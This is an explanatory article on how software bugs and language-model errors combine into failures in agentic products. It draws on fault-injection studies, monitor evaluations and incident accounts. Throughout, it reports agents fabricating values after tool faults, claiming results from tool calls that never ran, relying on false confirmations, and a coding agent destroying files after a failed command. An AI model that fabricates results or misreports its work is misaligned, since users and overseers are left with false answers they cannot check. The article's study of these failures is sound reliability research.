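# How AI model errors and ordinary software bugs combine in agentic products

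## The parts of an agentic product and what counts as a hybrid failure

An agentic product combines a language model with the ordinary software that lets people use it and lets it act. Examples include coding assistants that edit and run programs, and office assistants that read calendars and send email. The model takes in text and produces text, and conventional code does everything else, from storing customer details to opening files. Models misread instructions and make false statements, and conventional code has bugs. Some harm comes from the two together, and it is easy to misdescribe because an investigator who finds a fault in one part has little reason to check the other.

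An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The harness is the program that runs this loop. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's jobs include deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call and when it must stop. The context is all the text the model receives at one step, including instructions, history and earlier results. A model error is a wrong belief, inference or decision by the model, whatever its cause, while a software bug is a fault in conventional code or configuration. The two can look alike from outside. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can fundamentally change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same.

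### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a consultant types "move my Tuesday meeting and tell the client" into an office assistant. She has already logged in, and the product has opened a session, the stored state that ties a series of requests to one user and one task. The session gives the assistant access to its connectors, software that links an agent to outside services under a user's account. Access tokens for those services expire, and code has to renew them. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined a sample of faults from 40 open-source agent projects and found that failed authentication was strongly associated with fragile renewal code. The model receives no sign of such a bug at login. When a calendar request later fails, it receives a message such as "permission denied", which does not show whether the consultant lacks access or the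 software let her token expire.

Next the harness builds the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent does this. The harness gathers tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions, a note on the local environment and the user's message, and it resends the whole history with every later request. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) reports a bug at this stage, found while stress-testing a gateway between applications and models. Two processes serving the same session each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the slower one overwrote the other's turn. Every request still returned HTTP 200, the status code for success. If the lost turn was "never before ten, the client flies in that morning", the model receives a history that lacks this constraint but looks complete.

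Some of the material comes from a cache, a temporary store of data or computation that saves fetching or computing it again. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools, in which a server attaches a lifetime to the lists and documents it sends. If a busy calendar has a lifetime of an hour, the model may get a meeting's old time, correctly formatted and with no indication of its age. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the lifetime is only a hint about freshness, and the receiving software may serve an expired copy if fetching a new one fails. The standard's Python library, however, never serves an expired copy after a failed fetch and raises an error instead, as Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains.

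The model now writes a tool call, a structured request to move the event, and a parser has to recognise it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a parsing bug in which the serving software attached a stray formatting marker to a tool's name, so the harness rejected the name as invalid. In its next turn, the model responded as if the mistake were its own and repeated the call in a part of the output that the harness does not check for calls. It then stopped trying to read the file and ran a search instead. Other parsing faults are harder to notice. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) notes that some mismatches return a success code with an empty list of tool calls, which looks the same as a model declining to call anything. Such faults can be specific to one installation. The model Kimi K2 completed 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error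 on its maker's own service, but tool calling was broken when an engineer first ran it on the open-source server vLLM, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*.

If the parser succeeds, the harness passes the call to the calendar connector. MCP removed protocol-level sessions in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that must remember something between calls now returns an identifier, which the model copies into each later call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises servers to check on every call that the caller is authorized to access whatever the identifier refers to. Suppose the calendar server skips this check, and the model copies a colleague's identifier from earlier in the conversation. The server then moves the colleague's meeting and returns an ordinary confirmation to the model.

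The request to email the client then times out. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) observes that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in its history, and that a timeout alone does not show that the action did not happen. If the mail service cannot recognise a repeated request, a retry may send the client a second notice.

Finally, the harness adds the result to the context and queries the model again. This outer loop repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a final message. Bugs occur in this loop too. Shah and colleagues cite a faulty run setting in Langflow, a tool for building agents, that made the whole pipeline run several times and duplicated its tool calls. Unless the harness carries the history from one run to the next, the model receives what looks like a new request each time.

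### Why the model carries on

The model has access to the calendar and the mail server only through the text it receives. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) defines two hidden states of the world, s and s′, as observation-equivalent for a response o if P(o | s) = P(o | s′) and everything the agent can read before the action's effect becomes visible is the same in both states. Until the effect becomes visible, a policy that depends only on observations cannot tell the two states apart. After that, checking the calendar or the sent mail may show which state is the real one, if the service allows it and the agent has not already acted.

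Li turns this into a proof about timeouts, using a service that cannot recognise repeated requests. There are two possible cases. In the first, the email never goes out. In the second, it is still in transit and will go out after a delay δ. An agent that always completes the task within a time T in the first case must resend the email by then. If δ is greater than T + λ, where λ is the lag before sent mail shows up in a search, everything the agent has read before resending is identical in both cases. It therefore resends in the second case too, and the client gets two emails. Better reasoning cannot prevent this unless the agent knows an upper limit on the delay. An idempotency key, which is a label that stays the same when a request is repeated, does help because it lets the service act on the request only once.

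Most corrupted input is less coherent than that, and a model can sometimes catch it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks and injected one fault per run. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so part of the 58.8% probably reflects a general tendency to report problems. An agent can recognize an error message without knowing the task, but it can detect a wrong value only by comparing it with something else in the context, as when a fuel level exceeds the tank's capacity. For one pair of models, Kraishan also tried adding an instruction to check every result, but detection of wrong values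 barely changed (60.6% without it, 59.6% with it). The models tested, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the current frontier. Newer ones may do better, but they would still have no evidence of an error when the false calendar is coherent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) uses the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data at first contact without retrying or flagging it.

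Conventional programs often stop at this point. Shah and colleagues describe a crash in Haystack, a framework for building agents, after a method returned None, Python's value for "nothing", where the program expected a group of values. A crash ends the run before the program can send an email, for example, and usually leaves a record of where the failure occurred. A model that receives the same None in answer to a calendar query may well write that Tuesday is free. The difference is one of degree, since ordinary code also swallows errors, and no type check catches a meeting time that is merely out of date. But a model can find a plausible meaning in even malformed input, then act on it by taking steps that no programmer specified.

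### The counterfactual test

A hybrid failure is harm to which a software bug and the model's behaviour both contributed, and which would have been absent or clearly smaller if either had been missing. The test is to ask how much harm would remain if only the bug were removed, and how much if only the model's contribution were removed. Suppose H(b, m) is the expected harm, where b is 1 if the bug is present and 0 if it is not, and m is defined the same way for the model's contribution. The failure is hybrid when H(1, 1) is clearly larger than both H(0, 1) and H(1, 0).

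To judge whether the model contributed to a failure, we have to imagine something else in its place, and the result depends on what we choose. If the replacement does nothing, we would blame the model for every email the agent sends. A fairer replacement is a careful person who has the same text and tools and can check before doing anything irreversible. If that person would have caused the same harm, the model only passed on the effect of the bug.

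Three invented endings to the consultant's request show how the test sorts cases.

In a pure bug, the model requests an event at 15:00, but the connector mishandles summer time and writes 14:00. When anyone reads the event back through the connector, it makes the reverse error and shows 15:00. The consultant turns up an hour before her client. Repairing the connector would prevent this, but replacing the model with a careful person would not, because that person would check the event, see 15:00 and tell the client 15:00.

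In a pure model error, the calendar entry names Anna Berg and the address book is correct, but the model writes to Anna Bergman at a competing firm. All the software worked, so there is no bug to fix, and a careful person would have picked the right name.

In the hybrid case, the address book is down and its connector returns an empty list marked as a success. The model makes up an address from the client's name and her firm's web domain, and the notice goes to a stranger with the agenda attached. Correcting either error would have prevented most of the harm. A working connector would have supplied the real address, and a careful person who saw the empty list would have asked the consultant for it, though the notice would have gone out late.

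Experiments can approximate both removals. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* ran the identical agent on a corrected build of the server, and the parsing errors fell to zero, so the fault was in the serving software, not the model's weights. Li varied the model, the harness and the service's interface separately over 25,930 episodes. When a write had succeeded and only the acknowledgement was lost, weaker models repeated the write in 18% of episodes. Frontier models told to act exactly once repeated it in 0.5%, because they checked before retrying. The weaker models' duplicates are therefore hybrid failures, because a better decision was available and would have prevented them. When the request was still in transit, frontier models duplicated it in 56% of episodes, and the remedy was a change to the interface. Across the benchmark, letting every write accept an idempotency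 key cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

A single replay of an incident proves little, however. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the test has to compare rates of harm over many runs. It also fails to identify a cause when either the bug or the model's error would have done all the damage alone, because removing just one of them changes nothing.

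### Three forms of combination, and misuse

Bugs and model behaviour combine in three main ways. In one, as with the empty address book, a bug gives the model false input, and the model then makes a poor decision based on it.

A bug can also let the model do more than it should. Suppose the calendar connector has by mistake been given a token that can edit every calendar in the firm, and the model takes "my Tuesday meeting" to mean the all-staff meeting. The bug didn't cause the misreading, but with correct permissions the call would have failed. The limits that would block such a call often lie outside the harness. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can access, covers only the agent's own command-line tool, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

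A bug can also remove a check that would have stopped the model. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. If a configuration error turns off the confirmation window for email, an email goes out with a wrong address that the consultant would have spotted. This differs from the calendar token case, where the action should have been impossible, because the assistant was always allowed to send the email.

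One fault can fit more than one of these descriptions. The model's part in a failure may also be misalignment rather than a mistake, meaning a disposition to act in ways that developers or users did not intend and would not endorse. People sometimes disagree about whether an incident was an operational failure or an alignment failure, as when developers accidentally left test environments connected to the internet.

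Misuse is different because a person intentionally uses the system to cause harm. A fraudster who has the assistant send the client false bank details is misusing a product that may be working perfectly. The same bug can contribute to both, since a token that lets a misreading cause confusion across the firm would also help a thief who had taken over the consultant's account. Because the counterfactual test doesn't take intention into account, the definition of a hybrid failure must also require that nobody involved was trying to cause the harm.

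## When a tool fails and the model takes the result as good

A tool can fail without reporting an error. It returns a result in the usual format, the model accepts it as correct, and the user gets a false answer stated with confidence. A tool that refuses outright usually does less harm, although it gives the agent less information. Researchers have measured the difference using fault injection, in which they introduce a controlled fault to see how a system responds.

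### From half a table to a false total

In an example from Kaynar and colleagues, an agent has to add up the revenue in a table. The true total is $48,750, but a fault cuts the read short and the agent receives only half of the rows, with no error message. Unless it looks up the row count separately, the agent has nothing to check the result against, and it treats the partial table as complete. It adds up the rows it has and reports "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00".

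The addition is correct, and every figure in it came from the tool, but the agent had no grounds for the phrase "across all rows". The missing rows held $16,750, about a third of the true total, and someone who reads only the answer can't tell that anything is missing. Even a reader who knew that half of the rows were gone couldn't correct the figure by doubling it, since that would give $64,000, which is too high. The error happened when the agent silently accepted the half-table as complete.

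Stale data leads to a false answer in much the same way, except that the data was once correct. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, asked five agent configurations for the current population of India, but replaced the tool's up-to-date figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census count of about 1.21 billion. The tool's response included a year field, so the context contained evidence that the figure was old. Three configurations still presented the census figure as current. The other two gave recent United Nations estimates, and one of them also noted that the census figure was old.

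When a tool returns malformed data, the model has to decide what it means. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) describe a request for an account balance that returns the status "ok" but has the characters "#Zx!!" in place of the number. An honest agent says the value was unreadable. Others make up a balance or repeat the garbled string as though it were one.

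A "Permission denied" error interrupts this process at the start. The message contains no rows to add up and no field that could be mistaken for a balance, so an agent would have to invent any figure it gave. The agent can also use the message to report accurately that it could not open the file.

### Nine faults and four agents

Kaynar and colleagues tested this on a real file system with enforced permissions, real SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. They wrote 30 tasks, each with a known correct answer and a second way to reach it. The minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven per task. They injected nine types of fault across 2,100 runs by four agents, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A separate model compared each final answer with the correct one and labelled it correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported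 value stated as fact) or an honest failure. A second judge agreed with 94% of these labels.

The agents reached the correct answer in 18.9% to 67.6% of runs and fabricated one in 5.5% to 25.9%. DeepSeek-V4 was best on both measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct nearly as often (62.9%) but fabricated in 19.0% of runs, more than three times DeepSeek's rate, so a good success rate says little about how an agent behaves when it fails. The faults differed as well:

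| Fault | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Script exits with an error | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
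| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

Fabrication was far more common with partial data than with the other faults. The 15.3% rate for permission errors is close to the rate for malformed output, but agents seldom completed the tasks with permission errors, partly because the testbed stopped them from changing a file's permissions. Among runs that did not end in a correct answer, about 63% ended in fabrication when the data was partial and about 16% when the system denied permission. The 38.3% rate for partial data is probably an underestimate. In 84 of the 307 runs where that fault fired, it changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row.

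Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. They conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but the difference is modest, and a wider range of models could reverse the order. Most of the variance comes from other things, such as the task.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the content of the result is responsible. On 27 of the tasks, the researchers varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool, the faulty call and the persistence of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, in 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when they received an explicit denial. The rate of honest failures barely changed (22.8%, 24.7% and 23.5%), while the share of correct answers rose from 42.0% with partial data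 to 60.5% with a denial. So in this test the denial helped mainly by leading agents to use the other source of the data, which agents with a plausible but incomplete table had no reason to look for. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a denial, while the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 37% to 33%.

Among runs with faults that retrying could not clear, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for agents that repeated it at most once. This doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication. Partial data never produces a visibly failing call, so all runs with partial data fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. When Kaynar and colleagues looked at partial and malformed data separately, they found that agents had repeated the faulty call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and that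 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Agents repeated it more often in only 55 runs, too few to tell whether doing so helps. The data is evidence against the idea that agents fabricate mostly because repeated failures have left them short of steps, since most agents that fabricated had never treated the call as a problem.

### Why truncation is sometimes harmless

Sethi and colleagues found a result that seems to contradict this. They forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up a value in one of 16 fictional company systems and made sure the tool never returned it. Under a prompt typical of deployed products, the model gave dishonest answers in 14.1% of cases. Nearly all of these were fabrications, and the rest were refusals that cited an invented reason. When the tool reported a server error or a timeout, the rate was zero. When it reported success, the rate depended on what it returned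 instead of the answer: 45.3% for a redacted value, 23.3% for a corrupted one, 18.6% for stale data and 3.5% for truncated data.

Truncation was thus the least harmful of the unreported faults here and the most harmful fault in the other study. Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, which left a visible gap where the balance or stock level should have been. In the revenue example, by contrast, the cut removed some of the rows but left enough to compute a sum. The harm seems to depend on whether the remaining data can still produce an answer.

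Redaction fits this explanation, since the placeholder appears where the answer would be. But the 45.3% should be read with some caution, because Sethi and colleagues count an answer as fabricated if it repeats the placeholder as the value. "The balance is [REDACTED]" would mislead a reader much less than an invented sum of money.

### One wrong argument

A tool can also return undamaged data about the wrong thing. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) studied this with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The test software replaced one argument in the model's first tool call with a wrong but valid value before running the call. For example, it might change London to Manchester or move a date by 180 days. In the first case, the tool then returned a genuine result for Manchester. The agent could recover only by noticing that the result didn't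 match its request.

Gurram ran each task with and without this change, using the same model both times. A program then recomputed the correct result and checked the agent's calls and the values in its answer. Across 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where all the agent's calls in the altered run executed without a validation error, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This second increase is harder to attribute to the change, because those pairs were selected by what happened after it.

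Agents solved 516 tasks without the fault but failed 286 of them when it was present. In 157 of those failures, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. The model had originally written the correct argument in 152 of the 157, so the software introduced the mistake and the model passed it on. Gurram's scoring is strict, since a run also fails if the right call never took place, but in 135 of the 157 runs the answer itself contained values that the correct result did not support.

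The 52.4% error rate without any fault reflects how rough this harness was, since it did not show the models which parameters each tool accepted. When Gurram added that information for one model, GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy on fault-free runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The size of the effect might well differ in a better harness, although a valid argument would still pass the same format checks.

Common evaluation methods detected little of the damage. A panel of three language models compared the same answers with stored reference texts and put the increase in errors at 2.5 percentage points instead of 22. A simple text-matching score showed a small improvement. The reference texts described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the right values, so an answer could match the reference and still report the wrong temperature. A company that monitors its agents this way could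 have such a bug in production for a long time without noticing.

### Results of calls that never ran

In the same experiments, some models reported the results of calls that had never taken place, mostly because of how the harness read their output. In Gurram's agent loop, the model was supposed to write an action, stop, receive the result and only then write a final answer. But the harness, the program that ran this loop, set no stop sequence (a string of characters that ends the model's turn), so nothing made the model stop after the action. Its parser also looked for a final answer before looking for an action.

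Suppose a user asks for the weather in London. The model writes an action that requests it. Nothing stops the model there, so it continues with what usually comes next, a final answer containing a temperature. The parser finds the final answer, returns it to the user and ends the run without executing the action. The temperature is plausible, but no weather service supplied it, and the well-formed request in the log makes it look as though the agent had checked.

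Commercial models made no tool call in 469 of the runs with an injected fault, and in 462 of those the model wrote an action and a final answer together. Rates of fabricated tool use ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These rates are lower bounds because Gurram's counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge identified.

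By the counterfactual test this is a hybrid failure, because both the harness and the model contributed. GPT-4o used the same faulty parser and never fabricated a result, so the parser alone was not enough to cause the failure. A person in the model's position would not state a temperature before seeing one. The harness contributed too, since Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for calling functions. An easy fix is to have the harness stop the model after each action, or reject any final answer that follows an action the harness has not run.

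The bug can also make a bad agent look robust. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of the 175 runs in which Gurram tried to corrupt an argument. Its error rate was already above 94%, so it hardly changed. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gurram interpreted the same behaviour as the model rejecting 95% of the injected errors, but has since withdrawn the measure behind that interpretation.

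### Do newer models check?

Most of the models in these experiments are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Gurram's list includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and open models with as few as 3 billion parameters, and two of the four agents in the study by Kaynar and colleagues run on Llama 3.1. The exact percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for current products. There is some evidence on whether the pattern persists in better models.

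*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two DeepSeek models in simulated customer service. In one test, the airline's booking tool confirmed a change to a reservation but did not make it. The agents could have discovered this by looking the reservation up again. In 101 of 141 runs, they relied on the false confirmation, typically by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 17 of those 101 runs, the agent had already received data showing that the reservation was unchanged before it relied on the confirmation. In 27 it received the data afterwards, and in 57 it never did.

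The models behaved very differently. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation before relying on the change in all 29 of its runs, and was misled in one. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family, was misled in all 25 of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in all 30. So models can avoid this failure, but a newer model does not necessarily do so. When He and colleagues removed an interface cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation back, the number that did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115.

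Another fault moved a passenger's return date to before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same tool result, so the agents could have caught the contradiction without looking anything up, but all five models used the wrong date in every one of 149 runs. This makes it hard to blame such failures on missing information alone.

Extra reasoning may help, but the evidence is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. But when Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, the reasoning models' rate of reporting faults was 9.3 points lower. Their rate of changing the next action was 10.4 points higher, but they recovered no better. Differences in measurement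 may partly explain the disagreement, since Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it. The studies also made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from a given model, while Kraishan compared separately trained models.

### Which remedies work on which faults

Repeating a failed tool call works when the failure is visible. Mazumder and Lia built a workbench that records an agent's tool results, replays the run with one result changed, and then replays it again with a proposed fix. They tried it on 120 scenarios covering 12 types of fault. The best agent, based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105, and the weakest, based on Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. Every agent did worst on results that were stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty.

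Mazumder and Lia then added software to the Llama agent that repeats a failed call before the model receives the error. With it, the agent passed all 10 timeout scenarios, up from 3. It passed only 3 or 4 of the 10 stale-data scenarios, whatever they added. A timeout triggers the retry, and the second call reaches a working tool, but a stale result doesn't trigger a retry. Even if it did, a second call would return the same old value if the source itself was out of date. There were only ten scenarios per fault, and Mazumder and Lia wrote the stale-data ones themselves, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact scores. Retrying calls that change something, such as sending an email, also brings back the risk of duplicates.

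Instructions to the model have a similar limit. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after permission errors, but went from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. The instruction doesn't help when an agent mistakes half a table for the whole, because the agent treats its answer as already complying.

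Sethi and colleagues had more success when they instructed the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, which cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. A plain instruction to verify the result, added to the same prompt, cut them only to 6.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to the status line giving the model a recognised alternative to answering. They also examined the prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what a model should do when a tool fails. A large gap in their test is that every tool result was unusable, so it doesn't measure how often the instruction would lead a model to reject good data. The instruction lists errors, empty results, placeholders and unreadable text as failures, but not incomplete data, such as a table with half its rows missing.

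Kaynar and colleagues built a more elaborate remedy, a monitor that uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to watch the agent once an error has appeared and send it corrections. Before the agent can submit an answer, ordinary code checks whether the answer's main figures appear in any tool result, and recalculates totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. The stronger model then checks only whether the answer addresses the right question. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. The researchers moved most of the final check into code because an earlier version, which asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, had blocked 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

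The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%, but added about six model calls per run. Claude Haiku also fabricated less with the monitor, but it gave fewer correct answers. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs because no error had appeared to activate it. The final check does not help much either. In the revenue example, the code would add up the rows the agent had received, get 32,000 and approve the answer.

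Gurram tested a much cheaper monitor, which makes no model calls and withholds an answer after repeated tool errors or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. The monitor was worse than chance at picking out wrong answers. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the same model without a monitor had got 100 of these wrong, whereas 186 tasks picked at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. The agent gave fewer wrong answers with the monitor only because it answered less often. The monitor also failed to detect the swapped arguments, as its error check fired on 3.2% of runs with a wrong argument and 3.5% of runs without one.

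### An outdated wiki and a missing folder

Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026, including a six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out. According to Amazon, one incident involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Neither account identifies which incident this was, so the advice cannot be tied to the six-hour outage.

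The way the wiki led to the incident resembles the census example. An old page supplied information that had presumably once been right, an agent turned it into advice, and someone acted on it. But the advice reached the website only through an engineer, who could have checked it. Amazon says that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. That statement is compatible with a hybrid failure, in which bad advice starts an incident and a missing safeguard makes it worse. A company may reasonably treat the safeguard as the thing to fix. Nobody outside Amazon can judge whether the agent had any sign of the page's age, or whether a careful person reading the same page would have given the same advice.

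How far AI contributed to Amazon's other problems is also disputed. Roytburg cites the Financial Times, which had seen an internal document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months. Someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon confirms the wiki incident but denies that AI-written code caused any of the outages, and says the newspaper has corrected some of its claims.

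In July 2025, a product manager testing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, asked it to move a project's contents into a new folder. According to the user's published account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent began moving files as though the folder existed. On Windows, a command that moves a file to a nonexistent folder can rename the file to the missing folder's name. Each later file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, so almost everything was lost.

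It is unclear whether the harness failed to pass on the error or the model overlooked it. If the harness did not pass it on, this was a hybrid failure of the same kind as the airline's false confirmation. If the error was in the context, the model made the first mistake, and the move command's behaviour turned that mistake into data loss. Either way, a careful person would probably have listed the new folder's contents before moving anything into it, or at least after moving the first file, and the agent could have done so with one more command.

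## Caching and serving bugs that change what the model remembers or computes

An agent whose tools all work can still go wrong if the harness loses part of the model's context, or if the serving software, which runs the model on chips and turns its calculations into text, garbles the output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a detailed postmortem on one incident of each kind, explaining the causes and fixes.

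### Why products keep old reasoning, and why they delete it

The harness resends the whole history with every request, which can be 100,000 tokens or more in a long coding session. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. Prompt caching saves most of the repeated work. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the service stores its processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later request begins with exactly the same content. The tool definitions come first, then the standing instructions, then the conversation, and a change at any point makes the stored work unusable from that point on. Entries expire after five minutes, or after an hour for a higher price, unless another request uses them first.

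For most Claude models, reading tokens from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price, while processing uncached tokens and storing them for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price. A 100,000-token history costs as much as 10,000 ordinary input tokens if it is already cached, and 125,000 if it has to be processed and stored again.

A miss in this cache makes a run slower and more expensive but doesn't change the model's response. By contrast, a cache of tool results can supply outdated facts, and a faulty cache can return another user's data. In *Claude Code のキャッシュ、ツールを使ったターンだけ乗るようになった*, the developer suwa_nobu measured 18 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in September 2026 and found that 13 missed the cache on the second turn. The next day's release contained three fixes.

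The history also includes the model's reasoning, the text it writes to work out a problem before it replies or calls a tool. An edit to a file shows what the model changed but seldom why, so keeping the old reasoning helps the model stay consistent over a long task. The reasoning also takes up space, and users pay for it again on every request. With older Claude models, the service removed earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message. From Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, it keeps the reasoning by default. A product that needs a shorter history can delete parts of it or replace the older conversation with a summary (compaction).

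### A single deletion that repeated every turn

On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles sessions left idle for more than an hour, and the change went wrong. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, explains how. After an hour the session's cache entry has expired, so the next request must process the whole history anyway. Deleting the older reasoning at that point would make the request smaller. The harness was supposed to do this once, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning, and then go back to sending the reasoning in full.

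In the released version, the deletion setting stayed on. Once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request included an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning. The table shows the effect for a user who takes a long break after turn 3, where R1 is the reasoning the model wrote in turn 1, and so on. It assumes that reasoning deleted after the break stays deleted, which the postmortem does not specify.

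| Turn | Earlier reasoning in the context, as intended | Earlier reasoning in the context, with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 3, before the break | R1, R2 | R1, R2 |
| 4, after the break | R3 | R3 |
| 5 | R3, R4 | R4 |
| 6 | R3, R4, R5 | R5 |
| 7 | R3, R4, R5, R6 | R6 |

At turn 4 there is no difference, so a test that checked only the first request after a break would have passed. The loss could also be worse than the table shows. If the user sent a message while the agent was still running tools, the software treated it as a new turn and dropped even the reasoning behind the work in progress.

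The user's messages, the model's visible replies, its tool calls and their results all stayed in the context. Suppose that in turn 4 the model works out that a billing program reads dates in an old format, so it adds a small conversion function and leaves the main date code alone. In turn 6 the user asks it to tidy up. The context still contains the function but not the reasoning from turn 4 (R4), so the function looks redundant. The model may well remove it and break the billing program. If the model had mentioned the billing program in its reply to the user, the explanation would still be in the context. The bug therefore probably did the most damage when the model's replies explained little of its reasoning.

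The context didn't mark where reasoning was missing, and a model can choose a next step from a list of past edits and commands alone. According to Anthropic, Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd uses of tools. The postmortem gives no measurement of how much worse the work became. The nearest experimental evidence is Kaynar and colleagues' finding that agents fabricate more often when they can't write out their reasoning. However, that experiment stopped the reasoning altogether, whereas here the model could still reason afresh at each turn.

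The bug also caused repeated cache misses. When turn 5's request includes R4 and turn 6's request omits it, the two prompts match only up to the place where R4 stood. In the intended design, this mismatch would happen once, when the cache entry had already expired, but the bug made it happen on every turn. The service stores entries only at marked points, typically the end of a request, and each entry stored after the break would have contained a block of reasoning that the next request lacked. Most of the conversation therefore had to be fully processed again, so a change meant to save money made these sessions more expensive as well as less reliable. Anthropic believes the reprocessing is why some users separately complained that their usage limits were draining too fast.

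### Why nobody caught it sooner

The faulty change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions left idle, which a quick test does not produce. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One concerned message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

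Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the code from all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is weak evidence that automated review would catch the next bug, because the test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about. But it makes sense that the reviewer needed several repositories, since the bug came from how Claude Code, the service behind it and the reasoning feature worked together.

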